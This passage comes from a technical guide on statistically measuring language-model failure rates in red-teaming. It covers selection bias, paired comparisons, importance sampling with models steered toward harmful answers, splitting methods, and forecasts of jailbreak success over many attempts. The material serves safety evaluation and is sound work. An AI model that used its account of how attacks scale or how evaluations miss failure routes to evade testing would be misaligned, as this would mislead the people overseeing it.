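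A red team should not copy this weighting, because an attacker will use the strongest attack, not an average one. The red team can use half the scenarios to choose the strongest attack and the other half to measure that attack's success rate.

### Selection by developers

Developers can make a model look safer than it is by testing many versions and reporting only the best result. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and each fails on 1% of scenarios. Each checkpoint has only a 1.8% chance of passing a 400-scenario campaign without a failure, but if the 20 results are independent, there is a 30% chance that at least one passes. If the developer picks that one and reports an upper bound of 0.75% on its failure rate, the bound is false. A Bonferroni correction for 20 checkpoints raises the bound to 1.49%. The developer could support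 the 0.75% bound by running a new 400-scenario campaign on the chosen checkpoint and finding no failures.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes such selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. A few developers could test many private variants of a model and publish only the best. In a simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above a baseline of 1,200. A family of weaker models could overtake a stronger competitor that had submitted only one model.

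The choice of prompt, judge or test suite can have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the evaluation procedure can move the same kind of attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom. A developer who chose the procedure after seeing the results could therefore report whichever result looked better.

Reusing old failures is a less obvious form of selection. Suppose each of 1,000 scenarios fails in 1% of runs. Running each once will produce about ten failures. If the team reruns only those ten scenarios on a new version that is no safer, it will probably see no failures and may conclude that the new version fixed them. The team has to rerun both versions on those scenarios.

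### Comparing two versions

To compare two versions, a team needs enough runs to detect a change that matters. The chance of detecting a real change is the test's power, and a common target is 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs per version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 runs per version, which would produce roughly 24 failures in the old version and 47 in the new. Testing only for a rise takes about 18,500 runs per version. If the failure rates are ten times lower, both tests need ten times as many runs.

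Attacks that often succeed need far fewer runs. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 25% takes only about 55 runs per version. Kaur calculates that if an attack succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% on a safe one, a single failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure when telling a failure rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. If the attack instead succeeds 90% of the time on the unsafe model and 85% on the safe one, five failed attempts are less informative than one failed attempt with the first attack. However, resistance to one strong attack provides little evidence about rare failures in ordinary use.

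### Paired designs

Testing both versions on the same scenarios removes some of the noise from differences in scenario difficulty. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the scenarios where exactly one version fails. If the versions are equally safe, each is equally likely to be the one that fails.

Testing both versions on the same scenarios can reduce the number of scenarios needed, by an amount that depends on how strongly the two versions' results are correlated. If failures occur at random across scenarios, there is no reduction, and detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes 23,500 scenarios, each run once per version. A correlation of 0.3 reduces this to about 16,900. If the new version fails on every scenario where the old one did, and on an equal number of others, about 7,800 are enough.

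Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five open models on four benchmarks, for 40 comparisons. Pairing typically cut the required number of questions by a factor of 2.15. Even so, the benchmarks were too small for 11 of the 40 observed gaps, including every gap of two points or less. With a Bonferroni correction, which required 2.11 times as many questions, they were too small for 14 gaps. Kotawala also warns that a common shortcut, multiplying the unpaired sample size from some standard calculators by one minus the correlation, gives about half the number of questions needed.

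Pairing also guards against counting repeats as separate evidence. Suppose an older model failed ten times in the example campaign's 10,000 runs, and the new model never failed. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only 0.2% of the time. But if all ten failures came from one scenario, the versions differ on only one of the 400 scenarios, which is no real evidence of improvement.

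Pairing can't correct for a judge that treats the versions differently. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes different kinds of errors on the two systems, so their measured rates are 46% and 60%.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Medicine deals with these problems through preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. Kaur traces the requirement for preregistered, adequately powered trials to failures such as thalidomide, in which regulators treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety.

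A red team's plan should name the exact versions, scenarios, number of runs, judge, stopping rule and main comparison. It should also say which claims count as one family. Ten ranked models, for example, allow nine comparisons between neighbors but 45 between all pairs. Kotawala fixes the family before looking at any p-values. The choice of test can also matter. Two models in Kotawala's study differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, and the p-value was 4.9% with one version of McNemar's test and 5.4% with another.

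The team can still explore freely, as long as it tests what it finds on fresh runs under a fixed plan. It should also report every campaign it ran, including those it abandoned. If the example campaign's model had the fewest failures of five candidates, the bound rises from 0.75% to 1.14%, and a reviewer can make that correction only if the report mentions the other four.

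## Estimating failure rates too low to observe by repetition

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million to within half its true value takes about 15 million independent runs. Physicists and engineers have long faced this problem with rare chemical reactions and structural failures. They make the event happen more often, then adjust their estimate to account for the increase. Researchers have recently adapted these methods to language models, mostly to estimate the elicitation probability of one scenario at a time.

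### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the team runs an altered model that fails more often than the real one. Let p(x) be the probability that the real model produces output x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it is not. The real model's failure rate is

μ = Σ p(x) · h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x),

summed over all possible outputs. The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's outputs, in which each failure counts as p(x)/q(x), its weight. The team therefore draws n outputs from the altered model, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. A failure that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the real one counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every failure that the real one can.

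To find p(x), the team feeds the altered model's text to the real model and multiplies the probabilities the real model gives to each token. These probabilities have to reflect the product's temperature and other sampling settings. For an agent, the probabilities of the tool results cancel out of the ratio, because the tools respond the same way whichever model is using them.

Suppose an agent emails a private file to a stranger in one run in 100,000. An altered version makes each such run 20,000 times as likely, so it leaks the file in 20% of runs, and each leak has a weight of 1/20,000, or 0.00005. In 1,000 runs of the altered version, the team sees about 200 leaks, which gives an estimate of 200 × 0.00005 / 1,000, or one in 100,000, for the original agent. The number of leaks typically varies by about 13 from test to test, so the relative error is about 6%. Plain repetition would need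 25 million runs to reach the same relative error.

Judge errors are harder to spot in this setting. The 800 harmless outputs have an average weight of 1.25, because they represent nearly everything the real model does. If the judge wrongly flags one of them, the estimate rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 800. Reviewers should therefore check the flagged outputs with the largest weights first.

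### A route the altered model misses

Suppose the real agent also leaks the file by posting it on a public web page, in four of every 100,000 runs. The true failure rate is then five in 100,000. The altered version favors email and posts the file in only one run in a million. In 999 out of 1,000 such tests, the team sees no posted file and estimates the rate at one in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate.

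The team can't detect this from the sample, which still has about 200 leaks with equal weights and an error bar of 6%. A common check is whether the weights of all outputs, including harmless ones, average about 1. The missing leaks would lower that average by 0.00004, far too little to notice.

In the remaining test out of 1,000, one posted file appears with a weight of 40, and the estimate is 4%, which is 800 times the true rate. The method is unbiased only because this rare overestimate balances all the underestimates. Its standard error is about 25 times the true rate, compared with 4.5 times for 1,000 ordinary runs.

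The team can limit the error by drawing half of the outputs from the real model and calculating every output's weight from its probability under the combination. No weight can then exceed 2. A posted file would appear in about 2% of tests and raise the estimate to 0.2% instead of 4%. In the other 98% of tests, the estimate would still be five times too low.

Importance sampling, which samples from an altered model, always risks producing failures less often than the real model does. The altered model's probabilities add up to 1, so it can make some outputs more likely only by making others less likely, and the failures may be among those others. Without an assumption about what failures look like, importance sampling therefore cannot support a lower upper confidence bound than the same number of ordinary runs.

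The estimate does support a lower bound. It is never negative and averages to the true rate, so it can exceed 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of tests. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower bound, provided the team chose the altered model before drawing the final sample. In the example, the team could say with 95% confidence that the agent leaks the file in at least one run in two million.

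Failures found by other means can reveal a missed route. If an older version of the agent once posted a file, the team can compute the probability of that output under both current models. A weight near 40 would show that the altered version produces such leaks too rarely. This check covers only routes that someone has already found.

### Steering a model toward harmful answers

Angell and colleagues used 10,000 answers per request to test an importance sampling method. They built the altered model with a technique called activation steering. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers its network computes, on safe and unsafe examples, then averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. Adding a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely.

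Too much steering produces harmful answers that the real model would hardly ever write, so their weights provide little information about its usual failures. Two further settings keep the altered model close to the real one. One mixes the two models' probabilities at every token. The other switches back to the real model after a chosen number of tokens, after which tokens no longer change the weight. Mixing at every token limits the weight less than drawing half of the outputs entirely from the real model. If the real model has a 10% share in the mixture, the weight can grow by a factor of up to ten at each token, or 10^20 over 20 tokens.

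The ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same relative proportions as the real model. Every failure would then have the same weight, equal to the true failure rate, so a single output would give that rate exactly. Building this model would require already knowing the failures, so Angell and colleagues approximate it with the cross-entropy method. They generate answers with randomly chosen settings, weight the harmful ones, and pick the settings that make this weighted collection most probable. They chose the settings using 10% of the requests and then applied them to all the requests.

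The method's estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary answers would contain no failure 95% of the time. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, each tested with 20 ordinary but leading questions. The method had the largest advantage where the trait was rarest.

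The comparison is less convincing at the lowest rates, because one harmful answer in 10,000 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The researchers also left out requests that produced no harmful answer among the 10,000, although a red team would most need the method for those. Such requests made up 82% of the total for Olmo-3-7B.

Where the estimates are reliable, they show how much the wording of a request matters. The researchers had another model reword 309 requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated rate of harmful answers from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. For another, it rose from five in a trillion to 0.15%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the same request in other words. The figure of five in a trillion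 is too low to check by repetition, and it may only mean that the altered model missed the usual route to failure. Angell and colleagues also use extreme value theory to extrapolate to untested requests.

### Training the altered model

Steering requires examples of harmful behavior, which may not exist for a very rare failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model without such examples. They show that the squared relative error of the estimate is, on average,

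(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the share of the altered model's outputs that fail, and D measures how unevenly it has raised the probabilities of different failures. D is 0 if all have risen by the same factor. For the emailed files alone, r is 0.2 and D is 0, which gives the 6% error above. With the posted files included, D is about 128,000, but a team that estimated D from its sample would almost always get 0.

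Training therefore has to raise r while keeping D low. Failures are too rare at first to guide training, so it uses a surrogate score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. If failing means producing a certain word, the surrogate is that word's average log-probability at each step. A penalty for moving away from the real model's probabilities limits how much training concentrates on a few ways of failing. The penalty grows automatically when the observed weights become too uneven.

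The surrogate may also reward some harmless outputs, which only wastes samples. Leaving out an important way of failing is much worse, because the penalty cannot restore it. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command alone, because every failure includes it, though many harmless attempts do too.

The experiments covered 319 rare events on two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a given token in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. These events were chosen because their true rates can be calculated even at one in a billion. At each step of an ordinary run, the model gives the target token some probability, even if it draws another token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of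 the event's rate from every run. A red team could use this method directly for a failure that consists of a single token, but not for one that a judge has to recognize.

The researchers measure error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that 95% of repeated estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. The usual squared error can be misleading for rare events. In the file example, 100 repetitions of the test would most likely all give an estimate of one in 100,000, with a squared relative error of about 0.64. The average squared relative error over all possible tests is about 640, because it includes the rare estimate of 4%. The researchers' measure also leaves out that rare estimate, but it correctly shows that a typical estimate is off by a factor of five.

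The table shows how many outputs each method needs to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, for ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small. The last column includes the compute used for training, and a value below 1 means that plain repetition takes less compute.

| Event | True rate | Plain repetition | Altered model | Gain in computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token (average of ten events) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
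| Three tokens in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three tokens in order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times |

For single tokens in the same range of rates, the method reduced computation by an average factor of more than 800 at every output length and accuracy level reported for GPT-2 Small. With only 128 samples per estimate, the average error for events rarer than one in 10 million was 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. The method must be trained separately for each event, which takes 38,400 outputs, so it is not worthwhile for failures that plain repetition can find.

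The gains were much smaller for events that require several tokens, partly because these events were less rare. Requiring three tokens in any order also gave a smaller gain than requiring them in a fixed order, because there are more sequences to cover. Gains were generally smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2 Small. None of the events was a realistic safety failure, and an agent's run can be thousands of tokens long. An output's weight is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between the two models accumulate. If their probabilities for each token typically differ by 10%, at random in either direction, 1,000 failing outputs of 100 tokens give as much information as about 370 with equal weights. At 1,000 tokens, a handful of outputs would have almost all the weight.

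### Splitting and sequential Monte Carlo

Multilevel splitting uses the real model throughout, and breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If L₁ to L_K are rising levels of a danger score s, with failure at the last one, then

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

Suppose an agent deletes important data in one run in 100,000, and that a run must pass through five stages, the last of which is the deletion. One run in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of those at each stage reaches the next. The team starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first stage. It makes ten copies of each of these at that stage, including the state of the agent's files and tools, and continues the copies with fresh random numbers. After five rounds, it estimates the failure rate by multiplying together the share of runs that reached the next stage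 in each round. With 1,000 runs per round, the relative error is about 21%. Plain repetition would need 2.2 million runs to match that. The real error would be somewhat larger because copies of the same run share a history.

Sequential Monte Carlo is a broader family of methods that extend many partial outputs in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping others. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes *RareTrap*, which uses sequential Monte Carlo to estimate how often rare behavior occurs in models whose internals the tester cannot see. RareTrap sets the levels of severity automatically as it runs.

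These methods need a score that rises before the failure happens. If the score stays at 0 until the data is gone, no run looks more promising than another, and splitting is no better than plain repetition. The best score would be the chance that a partial output ends in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token, this chance is the failure rate itself, so calculating it means solving the original problem. A team can instead learn an approximation, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) do in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. When the only signal is whether the output failed, training this approximation depends on examples of failure.

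Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid this training in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They pause generation at intervals and sort the partial outputs into groups. If ten of 1,000 partial outputs look dangerous, the method might continue with 500 copies from that group and 500 from the rest. The dangerous group still represents 1% of the total probability, now divided among 500 copies. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, but poor grouping makes it noisy. Early in an answer, they group partial outputs with similar activations, because a judge's score is not very informative for the first few words. Later they switch to the judge's score.

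Researchers compared several methods for estimating rare failure rates on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 outputs. Each estimate used 14,336 outputs. At that sample size, estimates from plain repetition would have a standard deviation of 2.9 in 100,000.

| Method | Standard deviation of estimates, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Plain repetition (calculated) | 2.9 |
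| Weighted ensemble, activations then judge's score | 2.0 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's score only | 4.8 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 3.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 4.3 |

The best version of the weighted ensemble was therefore about as good as sampling twice as many ordinary outputs, while the other three methods did worse than plain repetition. The researchers also rank the methods by how close their average estimates came to a reference value, but that value is based on only about 13 toxic outputs in a million, so differences of 10 or 20% from it mean little.

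They also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per estimate. The best weighted ensemble came closer to the reference than the alternatives in all three categories they highlight. In two of these, the true rates were 2.6% and 3.8%, and plain repetition would have been about as precise. The test also suited importance sampling poorly. The method helps only when the altered model fails more often than the real one, and in the category with a 2.6% rate, the altered model gave harmful answers only 2.3% of the time.

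The same study includes a real case resembling the posted files. After drawing the samples for one story prompt, the researchers lowered the threshold for toxic text, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused the samples, both methods that alter the sampling gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had focused on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted. The best weighted ensembles stayed within about 2% of the reference. A team that expects its definition of harm to change should therefore keep some samples not tailored to the old definition.

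*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) works with complete outputs instead. Its method repeatedly cuts an output at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and usually keeps changes that raise a chosen score, then corrects for this preference. The paper uses it to estimate how often a children's story model writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 38% more computing than their own method. Small edits to an existing output may never reach a very different one that fails.

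### Early work on random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was among the first papers to study this problem for language models, but only the inputs were random, because Wu and Hilton always took the model's most likely next token. The failure rate was the share of inputs for which that token was a chosen target. They used models with one, two or four layers and calculated reference rates by running about 4 billion random inputs.

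One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger the target token. Another group split each input's activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, so that n inputs gave n² combinations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested both groups on rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of zero. Recombination avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the lowest rates, because it treats the two parts as independent when they are not.

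Parulekar and Liu also applied multilevel splitting to the activations. Their score was how far the target token led or trailed its closest rival, which shows progress long before the target wins. This method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. Splitting usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad, and recombination did better when underestimates were much worse. A safety team may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but such a method can still underestimate the rate of a particular failure.

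### A certain lower bound

Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible outputs instead of sampling at random. Each branch is a possible next token, and the model gives its probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that output. If the search finds several different harmful outputs, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the failure rate. As long as the judge's labels are right, this bound holds with certainty rather than at 95% confidence.

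The search extends the most promising partial output, based on its probability and on how closely its activations resemble those of harmful answers. It considers only the 10 or 20 most likely next tokens. Choosing poorly which outputs to extend lowers the bound but doesn't make it false. Once a partial output is harmful, the search counts its whole probability and stops extending it, since the judge treats every continuation as harmful too. This helps because complete answers have tiny probabilities. If each token has a probability of 80%, a 100-token answer has a probability of about two in 10 billion.

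The researchers tried four prompts on Phi-4 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, allowing about 1,000 generated tokens for each test. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no failures. The search almost always gave a lower bound above zero, but the highest was only about one in 750,000. For Phi-4 at temperature 1, the lower bound was about three in 100 trillion and the Clopper–Pearson upper limit was 28%, so the true rate could be almost anywhere between the two. In three of the four tests, the judge was a keyword list, which can also flag harmless text.

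A search of this kind can prove that a model is dangerous, by finding a lower bound above the permitted rate, but it can't prove that the model is safe. That would require accounting for almost all of the probability of harmless outputs as well. With just two plausible choices at each of 100 tokens, the search would have about 10^30 outputs to check. Developers can still study the harmful outputs it finds, and a team can use them to test whether an altered model fails to block any of them.

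### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Lowest rate checked against a reference | What it provides | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | Outputs only | Not applicable | 95% upper bound, about 3/n after n clean runs | Any |
| Angell and colleagues | Weights | About 1 in 10,000 | Unbiased estimate | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights | About 1 in a billion | Unbiased estimate | Gemma-2 (2.6 billion) |
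| Liu and colleagues | Activations, or a score for partial outputs | About 1 in 80,000 | Unbiased estimate | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Parulekar and Liu | Activations | About 1 in a billion | Approximate estimate | Four-layer model |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Token probabilities, plus activations to guide the search | None needed | Certain lower bound | Phi-4 (14 billion) |

Most of these methods are practical only for developers and outside testers with deep access. A tester who can see token probabilities but not weights could use a different prompt to create the altered model, then calculate each output's probability under the original prompt. This works only if the provider reports probabilities for text that the tester supplies. A tester who sees only outputs is limited to plain repetition or a method such as *RareTrap*.

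The methods estimated failure rates as low as one in a billion only for single tokens on small models. For harmful answers from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the evidence covers rates down to about one in 10,000. These studies did not test agents in realistic tasks, where a failure can take many steps. A team should first try a method on scenarios that fail often enough to check by repetition, using the same model and judge. It is encouraging if the method's estimates match the observed rates, but a match doesn't show that the method finds every way rarer failures can happen.

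The red team in the example campaign could do another 10,000 runs, this time on an altered model, with 25 for each scenario. If that model failed in 20% of runs with equal weights, each estimate would have a relative error of about 40%, small enough to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in a million. By comparison, 25 runs of the real model without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 11% in any one scenario.

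Even if all 400 estimates were accurate and below one in 100,000, the 0.75% bound on the average failure rate would not change, because the team would know far more about those 400 scenarios but no more about the ones it never wrote.

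## Forecasting from a small test to more attempts and more users

A released model faces attackers who keep trying long after the red team has stopped, and users who send requests that nobody tested. A red team can forecast failures in both cases by fitting a curve to its results and extending it. The forecast is right only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the data, so it lacks the guarantee that an upper confidence bound provides.

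### More attempts on the same scenarios

With 100 runs per scenario, the unbiased estimator of worst-of-k can't reach an attacker with 1,000 attempts. SABER, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, gets further by assuming how elicitation probabilities vary between scenarios. A scenario with elicitation probability p withstands N independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. SABER assumes that p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution. Averaging over that distribution gives the share of scenarios that withstand all N attempts:

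Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + N)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, this share is close to C · N^(−α), where C does not depend on N. Dividing the share at N by the share at a smaller number of attempts n removes C and leaves

success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) · (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of scenarios within 100 attempts, and α is 0.3. With ten times as many attempts, the share of scenarios where the attack has not succeeded is multiplied by (1/10)^0.3, or about 0.5. That share falls from 60% to about 30%, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is about 70%. It rises to 85% at 10,000 attempts and reaches 90% at about 39,000 attempts. With an α of 1, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would be 94%. Feng and colleagues write that risk grows fast when α is small, but in their formula a smaller α makes it grow more slowly.

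The team estimates α by counting the successful attacks on each scenario and finding the α and β that make those counts most probable. This method gives a scenario with no successes in 100 attempts a low elicitation probability, whereas putting its observed rate of zero into 1 − (1 − p)^N would predict no successes for any number of attempts N.

Feng and colleagues tested all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges on 159 requests from HarmBench. They made 10,000 attempts per request and used 100 of them to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. Its forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations. Its largest error was about six points, with a forecast of 82.5% and an actual rate of 88.6%.

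The actual rates ranged from 72% to 100%, and half were above 97%, where a forecast can be less than 3 percentage points too high. The test therefore provides little evidence about forecasts for systems that resist almost every attack, which are the forecasts a red team most needs.

### Why the safest scenarios control the curve

Scenarios that fail easily soon stop affecting the curve. The table shows the chance that a scenario withstands every attempt.

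| Elicitation probability | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

By 1,000 attempts, the first scenario has almost certainly failed, while the third probably has not. The rest of the curve depends on how many scenarios have elicitation probabilities near zero. On any one scenario, the chance of withstanding k attempts falls exponentially with k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average over scenarios falls more slowly, as a power law k^(−b), if the density of elicitation probabilities p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. If the elicitation probabilities follow a Beta distribution, b is its parameter α.

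Their explanation also accounts for an exception in earlier experiments, where attackers' success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law predicts. Attackers broke that model on all 159 requests within the allowed attempts, and it had no cluster of requests with near-zero success rates.

A small test is least accurate at measuring these near-zero rates. Suppose exactly one run in the example campaign had failed. If one scenario fails in 4% of runs and the others never fail, an attacker with 1,000 attempts at each scenario would succeed on 0.25% of the scenarios. If each of the 400 scenarios fails in 0.01% of runs, the same attacker would succeed on about 9.5%. The probability of seeing exactly one failure is about 37% in both cases, so the result gives almost no evidence for one over the other.

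*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends spending more runs on the hardest scenarios. Under its rule, the next run always goes to the scenario with the fewest successful attacks so far or, if several tie, to the one among them with the fewest runs. For a simplified estimator, the paper also derives how a team should divide its runs if it already knew every scenario's elicitation probability. Scenarios with a probability near 1/(2k), or one in 2,000 for a forecast of 1,000 attempts, would get the most runs. In simulations, the rule helped most when a few scenarios were much harder than the rest. On real results from mathematics, programming and jailbreak tests, the rule combined with a Beta fit gave better forecasts than older methods, but the researchers could not easily isolate the rule's contribution.

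If scenarios are easy to write, adding more of them may be better. In a calculation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 total runs, about ten attempts at each of 1,000 scenarios gave the most precise estimate of α.

### Disputes over the shape of the curve

A Beta distribution gives zero probability to scenarios that can never fail, so SABER predicts that an attacker with enough attempts will break every scenario. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of scenarios is unbreakable and the success rate levels off at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate. Suppose 40% of 160 scenarios each fail in 10% of runs. If the other 60% never fail, the success rate never exceeds 40%. If they each fail once in 10,000 runs, 100 attempts at each would break only about one of them, but 10,000 attempts at each would raise the success rate to 78%.

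Scenarios that nearly always fail can also make the Beta distribution fit poorly. The distribution passed a statistical check in nine of Feng and colleagues' 12 combinations. The other three had borderline results or unusually many scenarios with rates near 0% or 100%. SABER's errors in those three were 0.5, 2.3 and 6.1 points, so a poor fit did not always lead to a poor forecast, though the 6.1-point error was the largest of all.

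Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law. Biroli assumes that the logarithms of the elicitation probabilities roughly follow a bell curve, so extremely low probabilities are rarer than under a Beta distribution and the exponent rises with more attempts. Biroli fitted both distributions to results from up to 100 attempts on two small Qwen models, using 400 requests, and forecast up to 10,000 attempts. Beyond 100 attempts, the forecast share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of 1.2 with Biroli's distribution and 1.7 to 2 with the Beta distribution. Biroli's distribution also did better with a stricter judge and on requests left out of the fit.

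A rising exponent would make SABER's forecasts too low, and Feng and colleagues mostly found that they were. But Biroli's fit used 300 answers for each of the 100 attempts, far more data than SABER's test, and the evidence comes from small open models. On one of the two models, the versions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The choice of curve probably matters less for short forecasts than for long ones.

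*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) proposes a curve that starts as a power law and later becomes exponential. The share of scenarios that withstand k attempts is proportional to k^(−ν) · e^(−μk), where μ is above zero if even the safest scenario has a minimum failure rate. If that minimum were 0.1%, the attack in the example above would succeed on about 88% of scenarios within 1,000 attempts, instead of 70%.

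Biroli replies that the exponential part can result from testing a finite number of scenarios. Any finite set has a safest scenario, and once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the curve depends on that one alone. The exponential part is therefore real for the scenarios tested but may not apply to the larger pool they came from.

A judge's false alarms can create the same pattern. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of safe outputs, every scenario appears to have a failure rate of at least 0.1%. This is a realistic worry, because people who reviewed a sample of Biroli's outputs agreed with only 14% of one judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's. For one of the Qwen models, the exponential part began within about 1,000 attempts with the first judge but had not begun by 10,000 with the stricter one.

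Drawing a straight line through the success rates on logarithmic axes doesn't avoid these disputes. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the rates for different numbers of attempts come from the same runs, so they are not independent points, and that such lines can forecast success rates above 100%. A slowly falling part of the curve can also be hidden when there are few attempts. If the share of unbroken scenarios after k attempts were 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1, a line through its values at one and ten attempts would give a share of 0.08% after 10,000 attempts, while the true share would be 4%.

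### More scenarios and more users

More users bring new scenarios, and each may occur only once. Jones and colleagues forecast three kinds of risk for n new scenarios, which they call queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them.
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if each query runs once.

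Suppose 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given run. The worst-query risk is only 0.001% and no query exceeds the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each query is run once, is 63%.

To forecast these risks, the team has to estimate elicitation probabilities higher than any in its test. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for such problems. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central result is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the right one here is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. Their analogy with the way a model's errors fall during training is a reason to try this assumption, but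 it doesn't prove it.

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For each of the ten highest scores, it takes the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. If the Gumbel assumption holds, these ten logarithms lie close to a straight line when plotted against the scores. The method fits this line by least squares, extends it to the score that only one query in n should reach, and converts that score back into a probability.

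Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^(−6), the highest is 10^(−4), and the line passes through both. Going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. Each further tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks it by another third. The exponent for the worst of 10,000 queries is therefore about −2.67, so that query should fail in about 0.2% of runs. The worst of 100,000 should fail in about 1.7%.

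### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and used them to test older Claude models. Measuring every elicitation probability by repeated runs would have taken too many runs, so they mostly used the probability that the model would give one particular harmful sentence. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

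| Risk | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

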